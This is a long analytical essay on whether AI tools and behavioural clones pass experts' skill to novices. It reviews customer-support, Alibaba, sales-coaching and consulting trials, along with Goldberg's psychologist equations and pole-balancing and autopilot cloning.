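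Agents wrote well to begin with, mostly scoring between 4.2 and 4.7 on both comprehensibility and native fluency. With the assistant, comprehensibility rose by 0.24 points, and native fluency rose by about as much. Native fluency rose by 0.25 points among agents in the Philippines and by 0.16 among those in the United States.

These scores rate everything the agent sent, including the pasted suggestions. Suppose an agent's own messages would score 4.4 and the assistant's 5. If two in every five messages came from the assistant, the average would rise by 0.24 points even if the agent's own English stayed the same. Scores also rose among American agents, most of whom presumably wrote native English already, which suggests that the scores reflect the tool's writing. The researchers could check this by scoring what agents wrote during the tool's outages.

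Better English is still a serious rival explanation for the novices' gains, since most of the agents work in the Philippines and a misunderstanding can waste several minutes. If it were the main explanation, then among agents with the same experience and problem-solving skill, those with the weakest English should have gained the most. But better English wouldn't explain the larger time savings on unfamiliar topics.

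The fluency scores also give some reason to doubt that the assistant only copied its sources. Most of the agents whose chats it learned from are based in the Philippines, yet it moved agents' writing towards American English. It may have learned this from the best agents, or from GPT-3's original training text.

### Writing more alike

To see whether weaker agents began to write like stronger ones, the researchers used a program that turns a text into a long list of numbers, called an embedding. Texts with similar meaning or style get similar lists. Each list works like an arrow pointing in some direction, and cosine similarity measures how closely two arrows line up:

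cos(*u*, *v*) = (*u* · *v*) / (‖*u*‖ ‖*v*‖)

The top of the fraction multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the results. Dividing by the product of the arrows' lengths makes the score depend only on their directions. For the short lists (3, 4) and (4, 3), this gives (12 + 12) / (5 × 5) = 0.96. A score of 1 means the arrows point the same way, and 0 means they are at right angles. In the researchers' program, "Can you help me with logging in?" and "Why is my login not working?" score 0.68.

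The average similarity between chats by the top and bottom fifths of agents was 0.55 without the assistant and 0.61 with it. This increase is larger than it looks, because customers and their problems vary, and even one agent's chats from different months score only 0.67. After getting the assistant, the weakest agents also changed their writing more than the strongest agents did.

These results fit the idea that novices learned from experts, but cosine similarity doesn't show who moved towards whom. If writing styles were places on a map, the expert might start 10 km east of the novice, and the tool might be 10 km north of the novice. Suppose the novice moves two-fifths of the way to the tool and the expert moves one-fifth. They are now 8.2 km apart instead of 10, and the novice has moved further. But the novice is now 10.8 km from where the expert started, so the novice's writing is less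 like the expert's original style than before.

The adherence figures count against this explanation. Strong and weak agents used suggestions at similar rates, so both should have moved about the same fraction of the distance from their own writing to the tool's. If the experts had started further from the tool, they would have changed more than the novices, but the top agents changed less. The most likely reason is that the suggestions already resembled their writing. This is probably the best evidence in the study that the assistant passed on something characteristic of strong agents.

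That something could be superficial. Top agents may already have written more fluent and polite English, and the developer trained the assistant for tone. Brynjolfsson and colleagues report that the assistant learned to associate cheerful offers of help, such as "Happy to help you get this fixed asap", with good outcomes. A novice who picks up such phrases will write more like an expert without getting any better at finding out why the payroll won't run. The researchers also warn that a change in what customers ask about could alter the similarity scores, and they call this analysis "only suggestive".

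The researchers could run a sharper test on the existing chats by comparing novices' new messages, excluding anything they pasted, with what top agents wrote on the same topics before the assistant arrived. They used embeddings because nobody can write tacit knowledge down as a set of rules, but they could also easily count one of the top agents' habits, asking more questions before offering a solution. If novices with the assistant also began to ask more questions first, that would be much closer to evidence of expert practice than a similarity score is.

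### An experiment that could settle it

A firm could separate the explanations by randomly giving its agents different versions of the tool.

| Versions to compare | What the difference would measure |
|---|---|
| Documentation links only, against no assistant | Help with finding documents |
| A tool that only rewrites the agent's own draft in fluent English, against no assistant | Better English |
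| Full assistant with pasting allowed, against the same assistant with pasting blocked | Time saved on typing |
| Assistant with extra weight on top agents' chats, against one with equal weights | What the top agents' chats added |

The firm could test learning by switching off every version of the assistant on randomly chosen days, some after one month and some after three. On those days all the agents, including a group that never had any assistance, would handle the same practice cases with known solutions. Judges who didn't know which version an agent had used would score the diagnoses and the questions that led to them.

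If agents who had used the version that gave top agents extra weight then did better than those who had used the equally weighted version, expert practice would have passed through the model to the novices. If both groups did equally well and beat the agents who never had assistance, they would have learned something, but not because the developer singled out the best agents. If neither group beat the agents without assistance, the tool would have helped novices only while it was running.

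## Other workplaces: Alibaba, sales coaching and consultants

Trials at Alibaba, two Asian finance companies and a consulting firm can show whether weak workers also gain most in other workplaces, even from tools that didn't learn from their own firm's top staff. If they do, the pattern of gains in the support study is poor evidence of whether novices picked up expert practice. None of these trials varied how much weight a model gave to the best workers, so they can't replace an experiment that does.

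### Alibaba's after-sales chats

Alibaba ran its trial on Taobao, its online marketplace, from January 23 to February 19, 2024. It gave an AI assistant to 2,895 randomly chosen chat agents out of 5,940 with less than a year in the job. The rest kept the usual tools, which include a searchable library of ready-made replies. The agents deal with refunds, exchanges, shipping fees and repairs, and often handle two or three chats at once. Their chats last just under eight minutes on average, compared with about 40 in the software-support study.

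The assistant suggests what the customer's problem is and how to solve it, for example by speeding up an exchange. Agents can send a suggestion with one click, edit it or ignore it. According to *Generative AI in Action*, the assistant combines Alibaba's Qwen language models with other machine-learning algorithms and was trained on the platform's own service chats, order details and customer information. The paper doesn't mention labeling good outcomes or giving extra weight to top agents, so the assistant apparently learned from strong and weak agents alike.

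The job also leaves less room for tacit skill. Alibaba's written procedures give agents a set of permitted solutions for each diagnosis, so the manual already contains much of what a good agent knows.

### Having the assistant and using it

Agents who had the assistant used its suggestions in 28.7% of their chats on an average day. About 18% of them never used it, and 6% used it in every chat. Comparing users with non-users would be misleading, because agents with lower ratings chose to use it more. The researchers therefore estimated two effects. The effect of access compares all the agents who had the assistant with all those who didn't, whether or not they used it. The effect of use scales this up to allow for the chats in which agents ignored the suggestions:

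effect of use = effect of access on the outcome ÷ effect of access on the share of chats with a suggestion used

Access to the assistant raised the average customer rating by 0.042 points on a five-point scale and raised the share of chats in which workers used it by 22.8 percentage points. Dividing 0.042 by 0.228 gives an estimated gain of 0.184 points from using the assistant in all chats rather than none.

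| Outcome | Effect of access | Effect of use |
|---|---|---|
| Time to identify the problem | −7.9% | −27.6% |
| Length of chat | −1.1% | −4.1% |
| Customer rating, out of 5 | +0.042 | +0.184 |
| Share of ratings that were 1 or 2 | −1.2 percentage points | −5.4 percentage points |
| Customers back with the same problem within three days | No change | No change |

The division is valid only if access did nothing for agents who never used a suggestion. The researchers checked this by looking at those agents separately. These agents didn't get faster at identifying problems, as the method requires, but their ratings rose by an estimated 0.039 points, almost exactly as much as everyone else's. The margin of error is about 0.06, so the rise could be chance, but the check is too imprecise to show that the better ratings came from suggestions agents sent. Some agents may have read a suggestion and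 replied in their own words, which counts as not using it.

Customers came back with the same problem after 38% of chats, and the assistant did not change this rate. The researchers point out that it gave agents no new solutions and no extra authority. Customers may have been happier because they had less to do. They wrote shorter messages and sent fewer pictures, while agents replied faster and wrote a larger share of the chat. A model trained on these chats could learn to recognise a refund problem quickly, but not to grant a refund that the rules forbid.

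### Top agents with falling ratings

The researchers also divided agents into fifths by their average customer rating in the four weeks before the trial. Even the top fifth were fairly new, since most agents had started only four or five months earlier. The table's figures for use and average rating cover only agents who had the assistant.

| Agents, by earlier rating | Chats with a suggestion used | Average rating before and during the trial | Estimated effect of access on rating | Estimated effect of access on repeat contacts |
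|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest fifth | 39.3% | 2.18, then 2.98 | +0.81 | 0.0 points |
| Second fifth | 25.3% | 2.88, then 3.15 | +0.19 | −0.1 points |
| Middle fifth | 21.9% | 3.27, then 3.41 | +0.08 | −0.2 points |
| Fourth fifth | 18.0% | 3.64, then 3.67 | −0.02 | −0.3 points |
| Highest fifth | 18.3% | 4.01, then 3.85 | −0.28 | +0.9 points |

The weakest agents used the assistant most, and their ratings rose most. Among the top fifth of agents, ratings fell and more customers came back with the same problem. The changes in repeat contacts for the other four groups could all be due to chance.

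Averaging would explain this. In the example of the three agents, pasting replies from a model that copied the whole mix of agents raised a novice's score and lowered the expert's.

The researchers think instead that the assistant disrupted how top agents handle several chats at once. They estimate that using it made these agents spend 27% more time away from a given chat, answering other customers. Half of the switches between chats were to ones in their opening stage, where the assistant makes its suggestions. The top agents also took 17% longer to respond while resolving a problem and 19% longer while confirming that it was solved. Repeat contacts within ten minutes rose by 3.5 percentage points, but later ones hardly changed.

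The timing suggests disruption rather than averaging. Top agents were no slower in the opening stage, when they had the suggestions, and their problems came later. If they had been sending worse solutions, more customers would probably also have returned the next day, after those solutions failed. The evidence isn't strong, though, because the 27% figure is only marginally distinguishable from zero and a bad diagnosis at the start could also slow the rest of a chat.

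The researchers reject the idea that top agents relied too much on poor suggestions, because these agents used fewer suggestions than weak agents and were about as selective. That doesn't rule out averaging. A suggestion does harm when it is worse than the reply the agent would have written, so the same text can help a weak agent and hurt a strong one who uses it less often. The top agents also weren't very selective, using suggestions in 19.7% of chats where the assistant's diagnosis matched the problem they finally recorded and in 15.5% of chats where it didn't. In a survey five months later, about half of the 35 top-ranked agents who left comments were worried about accuracy.

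Neither explanation easily accounts for the size of the estimates. Using the assistant in every chat is estimated to raise ratings by 2.14 points for the lowest fifth of agents and lower them by 1.51 for the highest fifth. That would take the weakest agents from 2.18 to about 4.3 and the best from 4.01 to about 2.5, reversing their order. If everyone sent the same average replies, the two groups' ratings should instead converge somewhere in between.

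Mean reversion may account for much of this. Agents received an average of about 37 ratings each in the four weeks used to rank them. Individual ratings vary so much that luck alone would typically move an agent's average by about 0.3 points.

Random assignment would correct for this if the regression compared top agents who had the assistant with top agents who didn't. The researchers say it does, but the controls in their tables cover only each agent's usual level, the day and some working conditions, not how each fifth would have changed anyway. With only those controls, the regression compares treated top agents with untreated agents of every level.

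The ratings also suggest that the comparison was not with top agents in the control group. Top agents' average rating fell by 0.16, yet the estimated effect is a fall of 0.28. For that comparison to produce this estimate, top agents in the control group must have improved by about 0.12, when mean reversion should have lowered their ratings. Mean reversion could also affect the evidence on switching between chats, because an agent may have reached the top fifth in a month with unusually few interruptions.

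Random assignment supports the estimates of the average effects, which don't depend on the ranking. Testing the claim that the assistant harmed the best agents requires directly comparing the top fifths of the two groups, which Alibaba's data would allow. If the harm is real, looking at chats that agents handled one at a time would help explain it, because the harm should persist there if it comes from averaging but not if it comes from disruption.

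### Coaching salespeople after their calls

An AI coach gives advice after the work is done, so agents have to remember and apply it themselves. Luo, Qin and colleagues (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence Coaches for Sales Agents*, tested one in a series of randomized experiments. Griffith and Mangla, in *Coaching with AI in Customer-Facing Roles*, describe the setting at one company, where agents sold personal loans to existing bank customers. Each morning, either a human coach or the software emailed them excerpts from the previous day's calls, the mistakes they had made and how to fix them.

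Coaching can raise sales only if the agent learns something and remembers it at least until the next call, whereas an agent can send a suggested reply without learning from it. The software used deep learning and speech analysis to find faults in conversations. Luo and colleagues present it as a tool for analysing calls, which is different from a model that imitates the company's best salespeople.

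*Coaching Sales Agents?* (Luo, Qin and colleagues, 2020), a summary of the research, reports that the first experiment had 429 agents. Middle-ranked agents gained most from having an AI coach instead of a human one, while those at the bottom and top gained little. In the support study, the weakest agents gained most, but the two studies made different comparisons. Support agents without the assistant had no substitute for it, whereas every sales agent had a coach. The weakest sales agents may have learned a lot from the AI coach, but not much more than they would have learned from a manager.

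Luo and colleagues found different reasons for the bottom-ranked and top-ranked agents. The bottom-ranked agents, mostly new hires or interns, suffered from information overload. The software could identify more mistakes and suggest more improvements than a human coach, but these agents couldn't take them all in. The top-ranked agents had the strongest aversion to being coached by software.

The follow-up experiments changed how the agents received advice. In one, the researchers limited how much feedback the AI coach gave to 100 bottom-ranked agents, and their performance improved substantially. This supports the overload explanation and suggests that the original feedback contained useful advice.

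The other follow-up experiment involved 451 bottom- and top-ranked agents at a company that collects overdue loans. Some had a human coach, some had the AI coach, and some had a human coach who passed on the AI's feedback. Both groups did best with the combination, and bottom-ranked agents gained more from it than top-ranked ones.

The agents with a human coach and those with the combination both met their coach face to face, so the AI's feedback probably explains the difference in their results. The reason the combination beat the AI alone is less clear. The software sent its advice by email, and a face-to-face meeting might have helped even if the coach had only read the email aloud. The company left out middle-ranked agents because it was already satisfied with their results, so the experiment can't show whether they would also have done better with the combination.

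Polanyi's reply to the engineers may apply here. A list of twenty mistakes breaks a sales call into parts, but the agent still has to put them together, and a good manager may help with that.

Fouarge, Fregin and colleagues (2025), in *How AI-Augmented Training Improves Worker Productivity*, studied a similar combination at a European financial company with about 150 call-centre agents. The software labelled every call using categories the company had defined, such as topic, communication techniques and time on hold. Only the trainers saw the results, which they used in their regular one-to-one sessions. Before the software was introduced, they had based each session on three calls.

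Calls became about 10% shorter, with a drop of 17% for newer agents and 7% for more experienced ones. The newer agents put customers on hold less often to look for help, while the more experienced ones used fewer filler words and hedges. The evidence is weaker than that from a randomized trial, because the company chose which two of its five teams got the system.

This software didn't imitate anyone's replies, and the agents never used it, but newer agents still gained the most. Some expert practice may well have reached them through the trainers, who were former agents.

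### Consultants doing data scientists' work

General-purpose chatbots provide another test, because they didn't learn from the top staff of the firms that use them. In *Generative AI and the Temporary Upskilling of Knowledge Workers*, Wiles, Krayer and colleagues ran a trial at BCG, a large consulting firm. The consultants had to do work BCG would normally give to a data scientist, and most reported no coding experience.

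One randomly chosen group had 20 minutes of training in ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-4, and could use it for the tasks. The control group had the same amount of training in public resources such as Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer each other's questions. Each person got two of three 90-minute tasks, which involved coding, statistics and prediction. The researchers designed the tasks so that ChatGPT couldn't solve them alone. Data scientists did the same tasks without AI as a benchmark.

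The trial began with 986 consultants. The researchers report a sample of 573, and 487 people submitted work for the tasks. Consultants with ChatGPT outscored the control group by 49 percentage points on coding, 20 on statistics and 17 on prediction, but overall they still scored below the data scientists. Those who already had some coding skill matched the data scientists on coding and statistics but scored far below them on prediction.

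Since ChatGPT couldn't do these tasks alone, the higher scores don't mean it had surpassed the data scientists whose writing it presumably learned from. The consultants with some coding skill probably did so well because they could spot its mistakes.

Afterwards, the consultants answered technical questions without ChatGPT. Wiles and colleagues found no evidence that those who had used it did better than the control group. The control group had also been practising, with help from Stack Overflow, so both groups may have learned something. But if the ChatGPT users had learned as much more than the control group as their earlier scores suggested, they should have done better on these questions. Wiles and colleagues compare the tool to an exoskeleton, which makes people stronger only while they wear it. The ChatGPT users were also worse than the control group at guessing which problems ChatGPT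 could solve, and tended to overestimate it.

The results for learning were somewhat better in a 2026 trial with apprentices. In *Task Expansion with Generative AI*, Brosch, Langer and colleagues randomly gave ChatGPT to about half of 673 final-year IT apprentices in Germany, while the others worked without internet access. ChatGPT raised scores by 26 to 44 percentage points, including 26 to 31 points on tasks beyond the apprentices' curriculum. It also made them more likely to attempt the hardest tasks. After each task, the apprentices answered four questions without AI, and those who had used ChatGPT understood the material at least as well as the others, and better on several tasks.

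These questions came immediately after the task, so they don't show what the apprentices would remember a month later. The gain in scores is also hard to compare with the consultants' gain, because the control group here had no internet access, while the consultants were compared with people who had Stack Overflow.

Google Research's *Does better work always mean better workers?* (2026), which David Autor co-wrote, describes a longer trial with patent attorneys. After three months, AI had improved the work of lawyers at every level. Senior lawyers who had used it also showed better judgment than those who hadn't. Junior lawyers showed no average gain in skill, because more of them scored well but more also scored badly. According to Brosch and colleagues, juniors' work improved most while they had the AI, but only seniors did better without it afterwards.

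### Who gains, and whom the tools copied

| Workers | What the tool learned from or used | Alternative | Who gained most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software-support agents | GPT-3, then the firm's chats with extra weight on top agents | No assistant | Weakest and newest agents |
| Alibaba agents | Qwen, then the platform's chats and order data, with no reported weight on top agents | No assistant | Lowest-rated agents, perhaps partly through mean reversion |
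| Loan sellers | Analysis of agents' calls for mistakes | Human coach | Middle-ranked agents |
| Financial call-centre agents | Labels for calls in categories set by the company | Trainers without the AI data | Newer agents |
| BCG consultants | GPT-4, a general model | Stack Overflow and similar resources | Large average gains; those with some coding skill came closest to experts |
| German IT apprentices | ChatGPT, a general model | No internet | Generally those better at using AI |

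Of these tools, only the software-support assistant is known to have learned from a firm's own top staff, so only its results are direct evidence on whether a model can pass skill from known experts to novices. Alibaba's assistant learned from colleagues, but nobody has reported whether its training gave more weight to the best of them. ChatGPT must have learned a lot from skilled programmers, but nobody can identify them or compare its users with them.

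At the European call centre, software that did not copy any workers helped newer agents most. Fouarge and colleagues also cite studies in which AI tools helped less skilled taxi drivers and consultants most. Larger gains among newer or less skilled workers, as in the support study, are therefore poor evidence that a model has captured what the best workers do.

The weakest workers do not always gain most. Fouarge and colleagues cite a study of entrepreneurs that found high performers benefited more from generative AI. The gain seems to depend on how much of the help a worker can use, as well as how much they need. Suppose an AI coach could correct ten faults in a weak agent, six in an average one and two in a top one. If the corrections come in a long email, and the weak agent can take in only two, the average agent can take in four and the top agent will accept only one, then the average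 agent gains most. If an assistant instead offers a finished reply at the right moment, the weak agent can benefit from all ten corrections with a click, without learning any of them.

*Tutor CoPilot* (2024), a trial of an AI assistant for tutors, looked for expert practice by sorting 241,005 messages into teaching strategies and counting how often each was used. Tutors with the assistant were more likely to ask students to explain their thinking, which the researchers regard as closer to expert teaching. Tutors without it relied more on generic encouragement. The count doesn't show whether the tutors would keep asking for explanations without the assistant.

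## Early models that outdid the experts they copied: psychologists and pole balancers

By 1970, a psychologist had taken a model short enough to write on one line and scored it alone against the people it copied, a comparison that none of the workplace trials made.

*Man Versus Model of Man* (Goldberg, 1970) considers experts who seldom find out whether their judgments were right. For example, a psychologist at a suicide prevention centre judges each caller's risk from a few facts, such as past attempts and access to a weapon, but rarely learns what happened to the caller. The known outcomes are too few to derive a formula that predicts suicide. Goldberg proposed fitting a formula to the psychologist's own judgments and using it in the psychologist's place.

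Although the formula contains only what the psychologist put into it, it might improve on the psychologist by keeping their strategy and removing their random errors. People get bored, tired and distracted, and may rate the same case differently on different days, whereas a formula always gives the same case the same answer.

### Twenty-nine psychologists and their equations

Goldberg tested this on 861 psychiatric patients, using their diagnoses as the known outcomes. Hospitals and clinics had diagnosed every patient as clearly psychotic or clearly neurotic, and about half were psychotic. Each patient had 11 scores from the MMPI, a personality questionnaire, and 29 clinical psychologists had rated each set of scores on an 11-step scale from least to most psychotic.

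Goldberg fitted a separate equation to each psychologist's ratings. Each equation multiplies a patient's 11 scores by weights and adds the results. He chose the weights that brought these totals as close as possible to the psychologist's ratings. He did not use the true diagnoses in this step, so each equation was based only on one psychologist's judgments. Researchers later called this method judgmental bootstrapping. It is unrelated to statistical bootstrapping, which resamples data.

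He then scored the psychologists and the equations by their validity, the correlation between their ratings and the true diagnoses. A validity of 0 means the ratings are useless, and 1 would be perfect.

| | Psychologists' own ratings | Equations fitted to the ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Typical psychologist | .28 | .31 |
| Average of all 29 psychologists' ratings | .35 | .33 |
| Most accurate | .39 | .43 |
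| Least accurate | .14 | .16 |

Of the 29 equations, 25 beat the psychologist they copied, and the other four lost by .01 at most. When Goldberg fitted the equations to only a seventh of the patients and tested them on the rest, 79% still beat their psychologist.

Each of those 25 equations copied only one psychologist, so by outdoing that psychologist it outdid its best source. But the typical equation fell well short of the best psychologist in the whole group, and only two of the 29 clearly passed .39. The most accurate equation apparently came from the third-best psychologist, whose own validity was .36.

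### Inconsistency against insight

Clinicians believed that what mattered in an MMPI profile was the pattern, so that a high score on one scale could mean different things depending on the others. A weighted sum can't express that. By replacing the psychologist with an equation, Goldberg therefore removed random error but also any sound judgment about patterns. The equation comes out ahead if

*G*·*R*<sub>e</sub>·(1 − *R*<sub>s</sub>) > *C*·√(1 − *R*<sub>e</sub>²)·√(1 − *R*<sub>s</sub>²)

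| Term | What it measures | Typical psychologist | Average of all 29 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *G* | How closely the predictions of the psychologist's equation match those of the best possible equation | .68 | .72 |
| *R*<sub>e</sub> | How well the best possible weighted sum of the scores predicts the diagnoses | .46 | .46 |
| *R*<sub>s</sub> | How well a weighted sum of the scores predicts the psychologist's ratings | .77 | .89 |
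| *C* | How well the psychologist's departures from the equation match what the best equation misses in the diagnoses | .08 | .13 |

The left side is what psychologists lose by not sticking to their own equation, and the right side is what they gain from insights that the equation leaves out. For the typical psychologist, the left side is .68 × .46 × .23 = .072 and the right side is .08 × .89 × .64 = .046. The equation should therefore beat the psychologist by about .026, close to the .028 that Goldberg found. The typical psychologist had some insight, since *C* is above zero, but *C* would have had to reach about .13 to make up for the inconsistency.

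For the average of all 29 psychologists, the left side falls to .036 and the right side rises to .052. Modelling helped individuals but not the average, because averaging the ratings had already removed most of the random error. The equation had little error left to remove, and it lost some of the psychologists' insight.

The average beat 24 of the 29 psychologists but fell short of the best four. Averaging can't remove an error that most people make, and these psychologists seem to have shared some. *G* rose only from .68 to .72, so even their pooled judgment gave the 11 scores noticeably wrong weights. Goldberg quotes Cronbach and Gleser's earlier warning that an equation will also copy its judges' shared misconceptions. The same problem arose in the invented example of the three support agents, when the two novices made the same mistake.

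A clinic would therefore have done better to copy the best psychologist than to average everyone, but it would have needed to know who the best one was. Goldberg looked for ways to identify that person without using the diagnoses. How closely psychologists followed their own equations was unrelated to their accuracy. Agreement with the group wasn't a reliable sign either, because equations for the psychologists who differed most from the average were either much better or much worse than the average.

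Identifying the best psychologist required outcomes, just as identifying the best support workers required the company's "top" label. But a clinic that has outcomes for enough patients doesn't need to imitate anyone. Goldberg's earlier formula, which adds three of the scores and subtracts two others, had a validity of .44, slightly higher than that of the best imitation.

### Skill or just arithmetic?

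Beating a psychologist doesn't show that an equation has captured the psychologist's skill. Dawes points out in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* that any weighted sum is perfectly consistent, whatever its weights. If the skill is in the psychologist's weights, they should also beat weights from another source. To test this, Dawes and Corrigan generated 10,000 equations for each of several tasks, with weights that were random except that every fact counted in the right direction. They also tried giving every fact the same weight.

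| What the judges predicted | Judges | Equations copying the judges | Random weights | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis (Goldberg's data) | .28 | .31 | .30 | .34 |
| Illinois students' grades, judged by students there | .33 | .50 | .51 | .60 |
| Illinois students' grades, judged by students in Oregon | .37 | .43 | .51 | .60 |
| Professors' later ratings of graduate students | .19 | .25 | .39 | .48 |
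| Values that experimenters gave to ellipses | .84 | .89 | .84 | .97 |

The equations that copied people did about as well as random weights on Goldberg's data and clearly worse on two of the other tasks. Equal weights beat them every time. Dawes concludes that experts are good at knowing what to look for and whether each fact should raise or lower a prediction, but bad at combining the facts. He describes a study in which doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, recorded certain features and rated how severe the disease was. Their overall ratings didn't predict how long the patients lived, but an equation that combined the recorded features did.

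This makes it hard to treat Goldberg's result as a case of tacit skill passing into a model. Consistency and a form of equation that suits the task are enough to explain the average improvement. The best equation may be an exception, since its validity of .43 was well above the .34 for equal weights. But with 29 equations, one might have had good weights by luck, as some of the random ones presumably did.

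A support assistant could benefit in the same way, by giving consistent, sensible replies that depend little on any particular expert. It would still need someone to collect the facts by asking the customer the right questions. That task is more like recording the features of a biopsy than adding them up, and according to Dawes, experts are hardest to replace in recording the features.

### Where equations beat their judges

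Dawes knew of one published exception to the pattern. Forty-three loan officers, 27 from large banks and 16 from small ones, had to pick out the 30 firms that would go bankrupt from a list of 60. They classified 74% of the firms correctly on average, against 72% for equations that copied them. But when Goldberg rescaled some very lopsided financial ratios and reanalysed the data, 72% of the equations did better than the loan officer they copied. The outcome can evidently depend on how the researcher prepares the data.

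Kaufmann and Wittmann (2016), in *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models*, combined 35 studies covering 52 tasks, from forecasting hail to selecting life-insurance salesmen. On average, the equations' validity was .07 higher than the judges', with a 95% confidence interval from .01 to .13. Kaufmann and Wittmann count the equations as more accurate in 42 tasks, but their table of results shows gains of at least .01 in 35 tasks, no difference in 6 and losses in 11.

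The gain was .08 in tasks with an objective outcome, such as actual sales, and .03 where the standard was another person's opinion. Only four tasks were of the second kind, so the difference could easily be due to chance. Whether the equations improved more on novices or on experts depended on the analysis. In the main analysis, they improved on novices by .12 and on experts by .03. In a second analysis, which corrected for measurement error and covered fewer tasks, the gains were .17 for novices and .22 for experts.

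Novices and experts also mostly did different tasks. Students estimated runners' marathon times, for example, while physicians judged the condition of patients in intensive care. Only one study, of four weather forecasters, gave both groups the same work, and in that study the equations made no difference. A small average gain is therefore well supported, but an employer couldn't use these results to predict which workers would do worse than their own equations.

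### Learning to balance a pole from recorded runs

The psychologists could at least name the scores they were looking at, but people who balance a pole often can't describe what they do at all. Bratko's *Qualitative Reconstruction of Control Skill* illustrates this with an experiment in a computer simulation. A pole was hinged to a cart, and the operator could only push the cart left or right with a fixed force. The operator had to bring the cart to the middle of its track and keep it there for two seconds without letting the pole fall.

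Eight students each had 150 tries at the task, which ran at an eighth of normal speed. They saw only four bars, labelled A to D, and didn't know that they were balancing a pole. The bars showed the cart's position and speed and the pole's angle and rotation speed.

Two students who had succeeded at least once then tried to write their method as a computer program. After about a week and many versions of some 30 lines each, they still had no working program. The last version brought the cart to the middle and then let the pole fall. Yet standard control theory gives a one-line solution. The students explained that some of their decisions were reflexes. They had also paid attention to how long a bar had been moving in the same direction, which their program couldn't take into account.

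Later one of them, Andrej Zalar, gave a machine-learning program ten seconds from each of two recordings of himself doing the task. The program produced several controllers that worked, and most were much shorter than the ones he had written by hand. Like the handwritten controllers, they used only the current values of the four variables.

The comparison isn't quite fair, so it doesn't clearly show that the model acquired skill Zalar couldn't put into words. By the time he made the recordings, he knew what the system was and could watch an animated picture of it. He performed the task with special care, as a demonstration for a learner, and had to adjust the learning program's settings before it gave good results. By then, he might also have written a better program himself.

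The clone, as researchers call such a copy, also balanced the pole differently from Zalar. He usually kept pushing in one direction for five to eight time steps, whereas the clone changed direction at almost every opportunity, about five times as often as he did. Its movements looked more like those produced by the one-line formula from control theory. A novice who studied the clone's rules would have learned to balance a pole by a different method from Zalar's.

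Bratko got closer to Zalar's method by giving a learning program less precise information. He replaced each number with its sign, so that the pole was leaning left, leaning right or upright, and added the direction of the previous push. The resulting rules were simple. An operator who is pushing left keeps pushing left while the pole rotates left and as it swings back, until it is nearly upright, and does the reverse on the other side. Slightly uneven timing makes the cart drift left or right, and the operator can use this drift to steer it to the middle.

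The rules didn't specify the exact timing, so Bratko found it by experiment. The finished controller was far from the most efficient possible, but it moved the cart much as Zalar had and worked well even when the starting position, the pole or the cart was changed.

### The clean-up effect

Donald Michie, a British pioneer of artificial intelligence, coined the term behavioural cloning. Suc (1999) traces the first use of rules to capture a control skill to a 1969 paper by Chambers and Michie. In their work on pole balancing, Michie and his colleagues noticed that a clone could do better than the person it learned from, which they called the clean-up effect.

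*Automatic construction of reactive control systems using symbolic machine learning* (Sammut, 1996) describes how the effect arose in a flight simulator. Three people each flew the same route 30 times, from take-off through two turns to landing, which produced about 90,000 records of control actions. The researchers built a separate autopilot from each person's records because people fly the same route in different ways. One person might hold the plane level by adjusting the throttle, and another by repeatedly tilting the nose up or down.

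The learning program turned the records into decision trees, which are sets of branching rules. One take-off rule amounted to pulling back on the stick, once the plane is moving, until the nose is four degrees up. The researchers then pruned branches that probably reflected stray actions, such as when human pilots drift off course because their attention wanders and then correct themselves. Pruning seemed to remove these actions, and the autopilot flew very smoothly.

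This is denoising within a single source. In Bratko's records, for example, there were 106 moments when Zalar was already pushing right and the pole was either rotating right or not rotating, and he kept pushing right in 105 of them. A rule that always takes the more common action leaves out the exception. This makes the rule more reliable than Zalar if the exception was a slip, but loses some of his skill if he had a good reason for it. Goldberg's formula has the same trade-off.

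Nobody seems to have counted how often clones outperform the people they copy. Bratko writes that researchers "occasionally observed" the effect in every kind of task they had tried, including balancing poles, flying planes, operating cranes and machining metal. *Building symbolic representations of intuitive real-time skills from performance data* (Michie and Camacho, 1994) reports that clones flew a simulated F-16 fighter "under tighter control" than the pilot they had copied. Sammut describes a clone of a person who assigned workers to stations in a telephone factory. In 25 simulated shifts, the clone did at least as well as the person.

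The autopilots outdid their pilots only "occasionally," while Goldberg's equations outdid 25 of 29 psychologists. Even those occasional successes depended on more than imitation. The researchers who built the autopilots tested each set of rules in the simulator, increased the pruning until the plane went out of control, and kept the simplest rules that still worked. Selecting clones by their results added information that was not in the pilots' records, whereas Goldberg's equations had no such information.

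### Why small errors grow

Clones were also brittle. Sammut reports that the flight and crane clones couldn't cope with much variation in the starting conditions or with disturbances along the way. Camacho and Brazdil (2001) likewise note that the early flight clones, including the F-16 ones, lacked robustness.

Part of the reason is that good demonstrations contain few mistakes to recover from. In calm air, a pilot who has reached the right height and heading doesn't need to do anything, so the records contain few examples of how to get back there. Skilled pilots may therefore be worse sources than clumsy ones for learning how to recover. Bain and Sammut (2001), in *A Framework for Behavioural Cloning*, add that a clone has no representation of its goals. A pilot who is flying too low knows the plane has to climb, and can find another way to do it if the usual one fails. A clone only has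 rules that link situations to actions, so it may fail completely in a situation unlike any in its records.

Once a clone makes a mistake, it is more likely to be in such a situation, where it will probably make another. Suppose it makes a slip in 1% of steps as long as everything looks familiar, but after its first slip does everything wrong. The expected number of wrong steps in a task of *T* steps is then

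(1 − 0.99) + (1 − 0.99²) + … + (1 − 0.99<sup>*T*</sup>)

Each term is the probability that the clone has slipped by that step. The total is about 0.5 for a task of 10 steps and about 37 for a task of 100, so the clone makes about 70 times as many errors on a task ten times as long. This is why the upper limit on an imitator's loss can grow with the square of the number of steps. With real planes and poles, errors often add up more slowly, because a small slip may correct itself or leave the clone in a situation like those in its training data.

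Goldberg's equations didn't have this problem. A wrong rating for one patient doesn't change the next patient's scores, so the equations make about ten times as many errors on a hundred patients as on ten.

One remedy is to record people correcting for disturbances. Sammut describes later work by Arentz, who added random turbulence to the flight simulator so that the pilots had to keep correcting their course. Clones trained on those flights coped much better with changing conditions. In *Problem Decomposition for Behavioural Cloning*, Suc and Bratko instead have their program learn the path the operator tends to follow separately from how the system responds to each action. They report that this usually works better than copying the actions directly.

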